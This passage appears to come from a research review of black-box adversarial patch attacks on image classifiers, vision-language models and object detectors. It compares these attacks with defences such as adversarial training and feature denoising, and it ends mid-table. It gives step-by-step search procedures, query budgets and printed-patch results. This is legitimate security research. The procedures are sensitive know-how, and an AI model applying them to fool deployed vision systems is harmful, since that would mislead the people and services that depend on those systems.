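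Yang and colleagues later used this method as a baseline on ImageNet. Their version always uses its full budget of 10,000 samples per image and keeps the best. On ResNet-50, it cut accuracy from 72.8% to 0.4%, but the grey rectangles covered an average of 18.1% of the picture. Reinforcement learning with three grey rectangles took nearly as many queries (9,659) but covered only 6.6%, so its main advantage with plain patches was the smaller area.

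### Random search with a single patch

Patch-RS never accepts a bad move. It measures progress by the margin in untargeted attacks and by the target label's probability in targeted ones. Croce and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Fill the patch by layering 1,000 squares of random size on a black background. Each square's red, green and blue values are either 0 or 1, which gives eight possible colours.
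2. Repaint a random square inside the patch in one of the eight colours, and query the classifier.
3. Keep the change only if the score improves.
4. On every fifth query (every tenth in targeted attacks), try moving the patch instead of repainting it.
5. Make the changes smaller as the search goes on.

With a 20 by 20 patch and a budget of 10,000 queries, the repainted square starts about 13 pixels wide. It shrinks to 6 pixels after 50 queries and 2 after 1,000, and the last changes alter one colour value of one pixel. The patch can move up to 168 pixels in each direction at first, and this limit shrinks steadily to zero.

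The small patches found by Patch-RS changed ResNet-50's label on 79.5% of images. The attack used a median of 438 queries and a mean of 2,808. The mean is much higher because each failure counts as 10,000 queries; successful attacks averaged about 950. A white-box attack, which uses real gradients, did only slightly better, at 82.2%. The gap was much wider in targeted attacks with 40 by 40 patches and 50,000 queries, where Patch-RS succeeded on 55.6% of images and the white-box attack on 94.8%.

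The same search can produce one patch for many pictures. Croce and colleagues tested each change on 30 images at once, with the patch at random positions, and periodically replaced the images. Their 50 by 50 patches made VGG assign the target label to 70.8% of new images, compared with 3.3% for the best patch made with gradients on ResNet and transferred to VGG. The attacker needs no further queries once the patch exists, but the search takes 100,000 steps, or three million queries if each of the 30 images counts as one query per step.

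Keeping the changed pixels in one block makes the attack much harder. A related search by Croce and colleagues changes scattered pixels instead. Altering 50 pixels, or 0.1% of the picture, changed ResNet-50's label on 94.6% of images, and altering 150 changed it on every image with an average of 359 queries. The 20 by 20 patch has 400 pixels and still failed on a fifth of images. A border two pixels wide, which leaves the middle of the picture untouched, succeeded on 94.0%.

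Croce and colleagues explain why blind swapping works so well by analysing a simplified classifier whose score is a weighted sum of d pixels, each either on or off. The attacker wants k pixels that are all among the m most harmful. At each step, the search swaps one of its k pixels for one outside the set. If i of its pixels are already among the m, the chance that a swap adds another is

(k − i)/k · (m − i)/(d − k)

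The average wait for each improvement is the inverse of this chance, so the expected total is

E = Σ_i (d − k)k / [(k − i)(m − i)], for i = 0 to k − 1

Finding 50 pixels that all belong to the most harmful tenth of a 224 by 224 picture takes about 2,300 queries, while measuring every pixel's effect separately would take more than 50,000. The search needs fewer queries because it only has to find good pixels, not the best ones. In a real network the effects of pixels interact, so the formula gives only a rough estimate of how many queries are saved.

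### Evolutionary search over irregular patches

Yang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACT*, a different team from the one behind PatchAttack, let the patches take irregular shapes. They argue that earlier attacks lose effectiveness by optimising shape, location, number and content separately. Their method searches over all four:

1. Describe the mask, which marks the pixels to overwrite, and its content with a shortened list of numbers.
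2. Improve mask and content together by differential evolution, the technique that DevoPatch applies to the corners of a single rectangle.
3. Refine the content with an evolutionary strategy, a type of search that usually tries random variations of a solution and moves towards those that score better.

A further routine merges nearby regions into connected patches, so that someone could plausibly print them and attach them to an object.

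IMPACT's advantage over Patch-RS is larger in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones. Gupta and colleagues reprint results from the IMPACT paper for ResNet-50, with a patch covering 2% of the image and a limit of 10,000 queries. In targeted attacks, IMPACT produced the target label on 57.8% of images and Patch-RS on 20.0%. In untargeted attacks, IMPACT succeeded on 96.4% and Patch-RS on 93.6%.

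### Placing and replacing coloured strokes

STROKE, which Gupta and colleagues published in October 2026, covers the picture with thin coloured rectangles that look like scratches. In the main untargeted tests they are 24 pixels long and one or two pixels wide. The search chooses only each stroke's centre, angle and colour:

1. Try 25 random strokes, one query each, and keep the one that lowers the correct label's probability most.
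2. Add further strokes in the same way until the marks reach the area threshold.
3. Then take the strokes in turn. Remove one, try 25 replacements, and keep a replacement only if it improves the score.
4. Stop when the label changes or the queries run out.

A targeted attack uses strokes six pixels long and raises the target label's probability instead.

In step 2, the program keeps the best of the 25 strokes even if all of them make the score worse. Step 3 can repair such mistakes. With strokes of 18 by 2 pixels and a 1% threshold, the full method fooled ResNet-50 on 84.6% of images, compared with 64.0% without step 3. At 2%, the rates were 99.4% with step 3 and 95.6% without it. The version without step 3 stops once it has placed its strokes, so some of the gain comes from the full method's additional queries.

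About 21 strokes of 24 by 2 pixels cover 2% of a picture if they do not overlap. Each stroke is defined by six numbers (two for position, one for angle and three for colour), so the search has 126 numbers to choose. A square patch of the same area is about 32 pixels wide and has about 3,000 colour values. The small number of choices probably explains much of STROKE's efficiency, since shape seems to matter little. Circles of similar area succeeded on 96.8% of images on ResNet-50, and ellipses on 95.2% to 95.6%. Allowing random colours instead of white raised the success rate with 24 by 2 strokes from 95.2% to 98.4% and reduced the average number of queries from 1,125 to 796.

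The area threshold applies only to the batch average. Images that the attack has already solved still count towards that average with the few strokes they received, while the others continue to gain strokes. If 80% of images succeed with an average of 0.5% of their area covered, the remaining images must average 8% before the batch average reaches 2%, though a separate limit on the number of strokes may stop them first. The hardest images therefore tend to have the largest area covered, which favours STROKE in comparisons with methods that apply the area limit to every image.

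### A matched comparison of speed

Gupta and colleagues ran STROKE, IMPACT and Patch-RS on the same images and hardware, and counted queries in the same way. The tests were untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with a nominal area of 2% and a limit of 10,000 queries. The last column gives the average number of queries per successful attack, excluding the 10,000 counted for each failure.

| Method | Success rate | Average queries | Seconds per image | Queries per success |
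|---|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 | 646 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 | 437 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 | 863 |

STROKE's success rate is 2.6 percentage points higher than IMPACT's, or 13 images out of 500, and its looser area limit could easily account for the difference. IMPACT uses fewer queries when it succeeds, but its average covers an easier set of images because it leaves more of the hard ones unsolved.

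The methods differ much more clearly in running time. STROKE is about 100 times as fast as IMPACT and three and a half times as fast as Patch-RS. STROKE and IMPACT make similar numbers of queries, so nearly all of IMPACT's extra time must go into its own calculations.

This speed advantage matters most to researchers who run thousands of attacks on their own machines. An attacker who queries an online service also has to wait for each reply. If a reply took a tenth of a second, an average attack would last about 80 seconds with STROKE, 106 with IMPACT and 156 with Patch-RS. The number of queries would then affect the attack's duration more than the speed of the search program would.

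Success rates can also change when someone else runs the same attack. With patches covering 1% of the image, Patch-RS succeeded on 88.2% of images in the results reprinted from the IMPACT paper, but on 83.3% when Gupta and colleagues ran it. Small gaps between methods are therefore hard to interpret unless the methods were tested under the same conditions.

### Searches that see only the output label

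All these methods need the classifier's scores. When the classifier returns only its top label, the search needs another measure of progress. DevoPatch, by Chen and colleagues, uses the area of the patch.

*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes HardPatch, a label-only patch attack on models that take a picture and a prompt and produce a caption or an answer. The attacker sees only that text and searches for a patch in two stages.

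The first stage finds which parts of the picture most affect the model's text. The program divides the picture into equal tiles, blanks out one tile at a time and uses CLIP, a separate text encoder, to measure how similar the new text is in meaning to the original. It then ranks the tiles by how much the text changed.

The second stage fills the most sensitive tile with random noise δ and tries K small random changes Δ_k. Each change gets φ_k = 1 if it moves the text further from the original (or closer to the target text in a targeted attack), and φ_k = 0 if it does not. The program averages the useful changes and takes a step of fixed length in that direction:

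v = (1/K) Σ_k φ_k Δ_k

δ′ = δ + v/‖v‖

After a set number of steps, the search adds the next tile in the ranking. It stops when the text has changed enough or it reaches the maximum number of tiles.

The ranking takes one query per tile, and every later step takes at least K queries. Ai and colleagues rank each tile separately because testing combinations would need too many queries, so they miss tiles that are harmful only together.

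Although this attack has no access to probabilities, it gets more information than a label-only attack on an image classifier. A caption can change gradually in meaning, from "a leopard on a branch" to "a large cat in a tree", and the text encoder turns that change into a number. A classifier that returns only "leopard" gives the same response until the label changes, so HardPatch would need a different measure of progress to attack it.

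### Separating the search from the search space

A high success rate can come from a clever search or from a search space that contains many working patches. Yang and colleagues tested both explanations by running Metropolis–Hastings sampling and reinforcement learning in each of two spaces, using targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with a limit of 50,000 queries. One space has three rectangles of any size and colour, and the other has up to ten squares cut from the target class's textures, each covering 4% of the picture.

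| Search space | Search | Target label reached | Average area | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured rectangles | Sampling | 24.8% | 69.6% | 50,000 |
| Coloured rectangles | Reinforcement learning | 25.9% | 18.5% | 28,361 |
| Texture squares | Sampling | 99.8% | 10.9% | 14,345 |
| Texture squares | Reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 10.0% | 8,643 |

The choice of search space changed the success rate by about 75 percentage points, and the search method changed it by at most about one. The attack therefore succeeds because of its texture dictionary and the way it adds squares, while learning saves about 40% of the queries. In untargeted attacks with up to four texture squares, learning saved more, cutting queries from 3,523 with sampling to 1,137 and accuracy after the attack from 1.1% to 0.3%.

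The table shows that the choice of space matters much more than the search. It doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from texture, because the texture attack can also use ten patches instead of three and adds them one at a time.

The choice of position shows a similar pattern. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) introduces PatchBandit, an attack on object detectors. PatchBandit learns which parts of a picture are promising from simple measurements, such as how close they are to an object and how much local detail they contain. It also adjusts the patch's pixels and enlarges the patch when progress stalls. On the detector Faster R-CNN, replacing the learned placement with a simpler rule left the success rate almost unchanged (89.7% and 89.6%) but raised the median number of queries from 177 to 353.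 On another detector, YOLOv5, the simpler rule did slightly better on both measures.

The choice of search method affects success when good solutions are harder to find. Patch-RS and the gradient-estimating attack both look for a single 20 by 20 patch and can set its pixels freely, but Patch-RS succeeded on 79.5% of images and the gradient-estimating attack on 40.6%. With ready-made textures, so many combinations probably work that even a simple search finds one within the budget.

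### Patches in front of a camera

Nearly all these results come from changing the pixels in an image file. A patch on a real object must still work after it is printed or displayed and then captured by a camera, which may blur it, shift its colours and change its size. The classifier also receives a slightly different picture each time.

In a preliminary test, Gupta and colleagues photographed attacked images with a Pixel 7 phone from 20 centimetres away, without tilting the phone, and sent the photographs to ResNet-50. STROKE's untargeted success rate fell from 99% on the digital images to 46% on the photographs. IMPACT's fell less, from 85% to 52%.

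STROKE's lines are only a pixel or two wide in the original image, so slight blurring can mix them with their surroundings, which may explain its larger loss. IMPACT's merged regions should be less fragile.

The test is weak evidence about real attacks. The camera photographed a complete altered picture at a fixed distance, not a patch attached to a three-dimensional object. Gupta and colleagues also report no error rate for photographs of unaltered pictures. Photographing a picture can change the label a classifier gives it, even without an attack, so some of the 46% and 52% may be ordinary errors.

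Attackers can prepare a patch for the camera by averaging its score over random simulated changes in angle, size and lighting during the search, a technique called expectation over transformation. MohajerAnsari and colleagues give the printed patch of Brown and colleagues as an example, with a targeted success rate of 93% from one metre away and 98% to 99% in digital tests. Brown and colleagues had access to gradients, however, so averaging over many conditions took little computation. A black-box attacker has to query the model for each condition. Adding this averaging to PatchBandit raised the median number of queries on YOLOv5 from 1,079 to 1,582.

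MohajerAnsari and colleagues also printed patches in a small pilot. In one example, a patch changed YOLO's top label for a bicycle from "bicycle" (score 0.95) to "motorbike" (0.36). They report that a patch attached to a bottle kept working from different distances and angles. PatchBandit's median patch on YOLOv5 covered 8.3% of the picture in digital tests, about four times the nominal area in the matched comparison of STROKE, IMPACT and Patch-RS. Larger patches probably keep more of their pattern in a photograph.

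## What texture adds to a patch

In PatchAttack's tests, squares of class texture could produce nearly any target label, while plain coloured rectangles produced the target label on about one image in four. The two attacks also differ in the number, shape and size of patches they allow, so texture may not account for the whole gap.

### Grey, coloured and textured patches

Yang and colleagues compared plain grey patches, patches of a single colour chosen by search, and patches cropped from their texture dictionary. The grey and coloured attacks place three rectangles of any proportions. The textured attack, TPA, adds squares of a fixed size one at a time.

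All three succeed on undefended networks when any wrong label will do. The plain patches, placed by reinforcement learning, cut accuracy to 0.0% on all four networks, and the textured ones cut it to between 0.3% and 0.7%. The attacks differ more in the average share of the picture they cover:

| Network | Grey | Coloured | Textured, 4% squares | Textured, 2% squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.57% | 5.41% | 5.06% | 3.10% |
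| DenseNet-121 | 6.87% | 5.73% | 5.13% | 3.13% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 7.88% | 6.23% | 5.21% | 3.25% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 5.35% | 4.11% | 4.63% | 2.74% |

Averaged over the four networks, choosing colours instead of using grey reduced the patched area by 1.3 percentage points. Switching from colour to 4% squares of texture reduced it by only another 0.4 points, and increased it on MobileNet-V2. Halving the size of the textured squares reduced the area by about 2 points, more than either change of content. However, a 4% square must cover at least 4% of the picture, while a plain rectangle has no such minimum, so the comparison may understate the benefit of texture.

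Query counts are no better as a measure of texture's benefit. On ResNet-50, the coloured attack averaged 9,681 queries and the textured attack 1,137 with 4% squares. But the reward for plain patches includes a penalty for their area A:

r = ln(1 − p_true) − A/σ²

Once the classifier is fooled, the first term of the reward is close to zero, and the search can keep raising the reward by shrinking the rectangles. The textured attack has no size penalty and stops when the label changes.

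The targeted results differ far more. Coloured rectangles produced the target label on 24.9% to 27.7% of images and covered 14% to 19% of the picture. Textured squares produced the target label on 97.1% to 100% of images, and with 2% squares the attack covered less than 8% of the picture.

The textured attack could place ten patches and the coloured attack only three, so the number of patches might explain part of this gap, although area cannot. In *Robustness Out of the Box*, Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of number while keeping the texture dictionary and the maximum area the same. They ran TPA against VGG-16 on PASCAL3D+, a set of photographs of rigid objects such as cars and aeroplanes, and let it cover 10% of each picture. Splitting that area among four patches instead of one raised targeted success from 52.6% to 88.0%, but untargeted success only from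 91.6% to 95.4%. Yang and colleagues did not test ten plain squares, so nobody knows how much of the 70-point gap on ImageNet would remain if both attacks could place the same number of patches.

### Removing evidence and adding it

Yang and colleagues explain the targeted results by arguing that a plain patch can only remove information from the picture, while a textured patch also adds it. Removing information may be enough to stop the classifier recognising a leopard, but it does not favour any particular alternative. With a texture, the attacker can choose which class the added information supports.

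Suppose a three-category classifier gives a leopard image logits of 3 for leopard, 1 for vase and 0 for sandwich. If a patch hides the leopard so completely that its probability falls to zero, and the other logits stay the same, the classifier gives vase 73.1% and sandwich 26.9%. That is enough for an untargeted attack, but not for an attacker who wants "sandwich", and hiding more of the leopard will not help. A patch that raises the sandwich logit above 3 would succeed even if it hid none of the leopard.

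This account fits the broad pattern of results, but plain patches do more than hide pixels. Letting the search choose colours reduced the patch area on all four networks, even though a red rectangle hides exactly the same pixels as a grey one of the same size and position. If hiding were all that mattered, adding colour would only have given the search more parameters to search.

Plain patches also produced the chosen target label on about a quarter of images, compared with at most 0.1% before the attack. Covering part of a picture can do this only if the picture already contains some evidence for the target, which should be uncommon when there are 999 possible targets. The grey rectangles found by Metropolis–Hastings sampling might be an exception, because they covered about 70% of the picture and what remained may sometimes have resembled the target by chance. The learned coloured rectangles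 left more than 80% of the picture visible, and the rectangles' colours and edges probably supplied some of the evidence for the target.

The clearest sign that plain patches add information comes from *Shape Matters*, an earlier paper by Chen, Li and colleagues, the team behind DevoPatch. They placed a plain white patch at a random position and used the network's gradients to change only its outline. At the 3% area setting, the spiky shapes this produced covered an average of 2.4% of the picture and changed ResNet-152's label on 23.6% of images. They then replaced each shape with its convex hull, the smallest outline without dents that contains it. The hulls hid everything the original shapes had hidden and more, covering 5.7% of the picture, but they changed the label on only 5.0% of images.

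The white patch probably worked partly because the network responded to the edges and corners of its spiky outline, which the hull removed. If the patch worked only by hiding the object, the larger hull should usually have worked at least as well. The hull might sometimes have hidden evidence for the wrong label too, but that seems unlikely to explain a fall of nearly four fifths.

Adding evidence is therefore not unique to texture, but class textures may add more of it, and more reliably for a chosen label. One way to check would be to count how often each wrong label appears in untargeted attacks. If textures work by adding evidence for their own class, the network should give most misclassified images the label of the class whose texture the attacker pasted. Yang and colleagues report how often the network was wrong, but not how often it gave that label.

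### Results at equal nominal area

Class textures do much worse against other patch attacks when the area is small. Gupta and colleagues list the following success rates on ResNet-50 with a limit of 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Content | Untargeted, 1% area | Untargeted, 2% area | Targeted, 1% area | Targeted, 2% area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPA | Crops of class texture | 51.0% | 57.0% | 7.6% | 15.4% |
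| Patch-RS | Freely chosen pixels | 88.2% | 93.6% | 10.8% | 20.0% |
| IMPACT | Searched content in irregular patches | 90.0% | 96.4% | 38.4% | 57.8% |
| STROKE | One colour per stroke | 92.8% | 98.4% | 31.8% | 43.0% |

The figures for TPA, Patch-RS and IMPACT come from the IMPACT paper, and Gupta and colleagues warn that they did not rerun all the attacks under fully matched conditions. STROKE's area limit is also looser. The reported Patch-RS result at 1% is about five points higher than the one Gupta and colleagues got themselves. A difference of that size makes STROKE's 2.8-point lead over IMPACT meaningless, but is much too small to explain TPA's deficit of 37 points or more.

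Patch-RS also outperformed TPA in a more closely matched comparison. Croce and colleagues ran both attacks on the same 500 images with one square patch of equal size. With 20 by 20 pixel patches, TPA changed ResNet-50's label on 49.0% of images and Patch-RS on 79.5%. In targeted attacks with 40 by 40 patches, the rates were 6.0% and 55.6%. Cosgrove and colleagues also found that a single Patch-RS patch succeeded more often than a single textured patch on PASCAL3D+, with rates of 84.7% and 52.6% in the targeted setting.

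TPA's targeted success rate differs between papers. It was 6.0% in Croce and colleagues' test, where the patch covered 3.2% of the picture and the limit was 50,000 queries. The IMPACT paper reports 15.4% with a smaller area and a fifth of the queries. The two tests probably used different TPA settings, perhaps a different number of patches.

The ranking in the table also changes with the network. At 1% area, STROKE's targeted success rate rises from 31.8% on ResNet-50 to 71.8% on VGG-16 and 69.6% on ViT-B/16, well above IMPACT's 27.6% and 30.6% on the same two networks. TPA stays below 10% on both, although VGG-16 ought to suit it because TPA's textures come from the features of the closely related VGG-19.

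These results show that a crop of class texture is a poor use of a very small area. Pattern may still matter, because Patch-RS patches also have a dense pattern.

The starting pattern seems to matter little. Croce and colleagues also tested a version that starts with random vertical stripes instead of coloured squares and updates the patch by the rules of their earlier Square Attack. On ResNet-50, it succeeded in 78.5% of untargeted attacks and 53.7% of targeted ones, almost as often as Patch-RS. Later changes can overwrite the stripes, so this test compares starting points and update rules more than finished textures.

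### Whether many strokes make a texture

STROKE's results seem to contradict the claim that plain marks cannot carry out targeted attacks, because each stroke has a single colour and none comes from a picture of the target class. But a targeted attack that covers 1% of a picture uses strokes six pixels long and one pixel wide, so it needs about 84 of them if they don't overlap. Together, that many short coloured lines could form a texture.

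Untargeted attacks seem to need neither varied colours nor thin lines. White strokes alone worked nearly as well as coloured ones on ResNet-50, and when they covered 2% of each image, they also fooled ViT-B/16 91.4% of the time. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the thin strokes with coloured blocks of 6 by 6 pixels, the attack still succeeded on 93.0% of images on ResNet-50, about as many as Patch-RS in their own runs. About 28 such blocks cover 2% of an image, while Patch-RS can set every pixel of its patch separately.

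A researcher could separate texture from placement by taking a successful attack and moving every stroke to a random position while keeping its colour and angle. The mix of lines would stay about the same, so an effect that came from texture should largely survive. If the attack depended on a few strokes crossing an eye or breaking an outline, most of its success should disappear. Gupta and colleagues did not run this test. Their method places each stroke according to its effect on the score, so placement probably plays a large role, but this does not rule out texture.

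### Patches made on VGG-19

The patches that Yang and colleagues made with VGG-19's gradients have plenty of pattern but do not use class textures. Their almost complete failure in targeted attacks on other networks is only part of the result, because they still caused some untargeted errors:

| Network | Target label produced | Accuracy, before and after (untargeted) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 98.2% | After: 0.2% |
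| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 72.8% → 62.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.7% | 74.1% → 57.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 0.1% | 76.2% → 65.3% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.1% | 68.8% → 56.0% |

With the patches added, the four other networks misclassified between 14% and 22% of the images they had originally classified correctly. Some of these errors may have occurred because the patches covered 9% of the picture. Without results for a plain patch of the same size in the same positions, we can't tell how much the pattern contributed.

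Yang and colleagues take these results as evidence that their dictionary is better, but only the dictionary attack used a search to adapt to each new network. For a fair comparison, the attacker could either paste one dictionary crop on each picture without any queries, or let the same search choose positions and crops for the gradient-made patches. Crops from ordinary photographs of the target class rarely worked at random positions in Casper and colleagues' tests, so dictionary crops might also do badly without a search.

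### The missing control

To measure the effect of texture, an experiment should keep the search, the query limit, and the size and maximum number of patches the same, and change only what the patches contain. For a targeted attack with TPA's squares, the useful alternatives are:

| Content of the squares | What remains of the target texture | What a similar success rate would mean |
|---|---|---|
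| Texture from an unrelated class | Only general features of natural textures | The texture need not match the target |
| Target texture cut into small tiles and shuffled | Colours and fine pattern | Eyes, ears and other larger parts are unnecessary |
| Target texture with every pixel shuffled | Exact mix of colours | Pattern is unnecessary |
| Plain square in the texture's average colour | Average colour | Colour, edges and covering the picture are enough |

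In an untargeted attack, the most informative comparison would be a patch with texture from the correct class. Leopard fur pasted on a leopard should add evidence for "leopard", so any success would have to come from the patch hiding parts of the animal, adding edges or disrupting its shape.

None of these attack papers compares patches that differ only in content. PatchAttack tests Metropolis–Hastings sampling with both coloured rectangles and textured squares, which keeps the search method the same, but the number, shape and size of the patches change along with the content.

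*Shape Matters* offers a closer comparison for untargeted attacks, because it keeps the number of patches and their approximate area the same and does not search for a position. At about 1% area, white circles and squares changed ResNet-152's label on 0.6% to 1.2% of images, while circles and squares with gradient-optimised content changed it on 67.5% to 74.4%. At about 3% area, white patches changed the label on 1.3% to 3.3% of images and optimised patches on 95.9% to 97.8%.

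This is strong evidence that a patch's content matters when the attacker cannot choose its position, but it probably exaggerates the benefit over a well-placed plain patch. White patches at random positions almost always failed. Yang and colleagues' coloured patches, with searched positions and proportions, fooled ResNet-50 on every image and covered 5.4% of the picture on average. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* also found stable hot-spots on ResNet-50, where the same patch does more damage than elsewhere. A good position seems to matter much more for a plain patch than for an optimised one.

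Chen and colleagues also printed patches and photographed them next to real objects. On 50 photographs, the network's error rate was 16% without a patch, 30% with a specially shaped white patch and 60% with a patch whose shape and content they had both optimised. The content therefore increased the error rate more than the shape did, even after printing. But they made the content with gradients for a particular network and picture, and did not test fur, scales or any other class texture in its place.

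## Why defences built for small pixel changes fail, and how far

On ordinary networks, textured squares were slightly more effective than plain coloured rectangles in untargeted attacks and much more effective in targeted ones. On a network hardened against small pixel changes, plain rectangles caused an error on every image and needed only about a tenth of the area of the textured squares. The defence therefore failed at least as badly against plain rectangles as against textured squares.

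### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked versions of its own training images. Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2017, as a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, E for the average over training images x with labels y, and δ for the attacker's change, whose norm may not exceed ε. The inner maximum is the loss after the most damaging change allowed. For the outer minimum, training adjusts the weights so that even this change does little harm.

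Finding the exact inner maximum is impractical for a large network, so the training program approximates it with projected gradient descent. After each step, it brings any pixel value that has changed by more than ε back to that limit.

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) describe a full recipe for training on ImageNet in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They let each pixel value change by up to 16 on a scale of 256, about four times the common limit of 4/255. They attack every batch of images with 30 gradient steps, then update the weights once, using only the attacked images. This takes roughly 30 times as much computation as usual training. Training a ResNet-152 took about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors.

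Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because a stronger attack may find a change that the training attack missed. On the best network of Xie and colleagues, accuracy was 55.7% under a ten-step gradient attack and 42.6% under a 2,000-step attack. The public ranking RobustBench therefore uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports one ImageNet network with 48.4% accuracy after 100 gradient steps but 42.4% under AutoAttack.

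In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the 30 ImageNet networks that RobustBench lists for L-infinity changes of up to 4/255. The leader, a vision transformer called MeanSparse Swin-L, labels 78.80% of unaltered images correctly but only 62.12% under attack within that limit, a loss of about a fifth of its correct predictions. The averages for all 30 networks are 73.1% and 46.7%.

### Feature denoising

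Xie and colleagues noticed that a small change in the pixels grows as it passes through a network, until the feature maps respond strongly in regions that contain nothing relevant. They added four denoising blocks to a ResNet to suppress these responses. The best version computes a weighted average over all positions j for each position i:

y_i = (1/C) Σ_j w(x_i, x_j) · x_j

The weight w is large when the features at the two positions are similar, and C rescales the total. Averaging many similar positions cancels noise that varies between them. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that denoising can also remove information the classifier needs. The block therefore adds its result to the original features instead of replacing them.

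Adding denoising blocks to an adversarially trained ResNet-152 raised its accuracy under the ten-step attack from 52.5% to 55.7%. Most of the protection in "feature denoising" therefore comes from adversarial training. The defence covers the same set of changes as the training attack and offers no proof of robustness.

The network also won the defence track of a 2018 competition against 48 unknown attackers. It scored 50.6% under an all-or-nothing rule, about ten points more than the runner-up.

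### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does come with a proof. The program makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and returns the label that the network gives most often. Suppose that label appears on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change with an L2 norm below

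R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. In the worst case, a change with an L2 norm of r lowers the share from Φ(z) to Φ(z − r/σ). The label is safe as long as the share stays above one half, which means as long as r is less than σz.

With σ at 0.5 and p at 99%, the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.2. The example patch that changed 4% of the pixels by 0.4 has an L2 norm of 31. Covering it at the same p would take noise with a standard deviation of about 13, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and nothing of the picture would remain. The guarantee therefore does not cover the patch, but this does not prove that the patch would fool a smoothed classifier. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues tested a smoothed classifier.

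### JPEG compression and feature squeezing

Some defences clean up the image before it reaches the network. JPEG compression, for example, divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It usually rounds the finest patterns most coarsely, so faint, fine-grained noise tends to disappear.

Feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels or smooths the picture by combining neighbouring pixels. With b bits per colour value, the reduction is

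x′ = round(x · (2ᵇ − 1)) / (2ᵇ − 1)

Four bits leave 16 levels, spaced 17/255 apart. Rounding usually removes a change of 4/255, but if the original value is close to a rounding boundary, the same change can push it to the next level, making the change 17/255.

Neither method guarantees robustness to changes within a stated norm bound. JPEG compression works best against fine detail, colour reduction against small changes in pixel values, and smoothing against changes only a few pixels wide. A patch of leopard fur added to an image should survive all three about as well as a photo of a real leopard does.

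### Patches against feature denoising

Yang and colleagues attacked the feature-denoising ResNet-152 with plain coloured rectangles and with textured squares. The last two columns give the results of the same attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Untargeted attack | Accuracy, before and after | Area | Queries | Area on ResNet-50 | Queries on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured rectangles | 61.6% → 0.0% | 0.48% | 9,287 | 5.41% | 9,681 |
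| Textured 4% squares | 61.6% → 1.6% | 4.71% | 919 | 5.06% | 1,137 |
| Textured squares, labelled N8_10% | 61.6% → 1.3% | 2.91% | 867 | 3.10% (2% squares) | 983 (2% squares) |

The label N8_10% means up to eight squares of 10% each, which does not fit an average area of 2.91%. Even if the average included the 38.4% of images that the network already got wrong, with a patch area of zero, it would be at least 6.2%. The label is probably a misprint for N8_2%, the setting that Yang and colleagues used on ordinary networks.

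For comparison, Yang and colleagues cite a white-box gradient attack that left 45.5% accuracy after 100 steps. The patches lowered accuracy far more without access to the weights, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because the gradient attack had to push each image towards one random wrong label, while the patches could cause any error. An untargeted gradient attack would probably have left accuracy below 45.5%.

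The three plain rectangles together needed only 0.48% of the picture's area. On a 224 by 224 picture, that is about 240 pixels, or a square 15 or 16 pixels wide. The table shows that an attacker can break this defence without any texture, but it doesn't show that plain colour is better than texture at equal size, because the textured attack's smallest possible patch was several times larger than the three rectangles combined.

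In targeted attacks, the defence had opposite effects on the two kinds of patch. Each cell gives the result on the ordinary ResNet-50 first, then on the defended network.

| Targeted attack | Target label reached | Area | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured rectangles | 25.9% → 38.3% | 18.5% → 6.4% | 28,361 → 27,464 |
| Textured 2% squares | 97.6% → 84.0% | 7.8% → 9.7% | 15,728 → 22,196 |
| Textured 4% squares | 99.7% → 94.6% | 10.0% → 13.4% | 8,643 → 13,932 |
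| Textured 10% squares | 100% → 99.3% | 15.4% → 20.9% | 3,747 → 6,920 |

Textured squares still succeeded easily, but they needed 25% to 36% more area and 41% to 85% more queries than on the ordinary network. Plain rectangles succeeded more often and covered about a third of the area. The defence therefore gave some protection against class textures, even though they lie far outside its norm limit, but none against plain colour. However, the two networks differ in depth as well as in training, so an ordinary ResNet-152 would have been the proper comparison.

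### Strokes against adversarially trained networks

Gupta and colleagues tested more closely matched networks, all three of them ResNet-50s. They used the untargeted form of STROKE, which paints thin coloured rectangles, at a nominal area of 2%.

| ResNet-50 | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.4% | 796 |
| Adversarial training, L2 limit of 3.0 | 100% | 381 |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity limit of 4/255 | 100% | 243 |

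Both defended networks were easier to fool than the undefended one, where even the successful attacks averaged 646 queries.

At 25 queries per stroke, 243 queries correspond to about ten strokes, which cover at most about 1% of the picture at the size used in the main tests. STROKE's loose area limit is therefore unlikely to explain its success here.

### Texture transfer against the same kinds of defence

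Bhattad and colleagues used their texture-transfer attack to make images that fooled an ordinary ResNet-50. They then tested the images on other networks or cleaned them up before classification. The table shows how often the images still fooled the classifier, with ranges covering four versions of each attack.

| Attack | After JPEG | After reduction to 4 bits | After 3 by 3 smoothing | Ordinary ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained ResNet-152 |
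|---|---|---|---|---|---|
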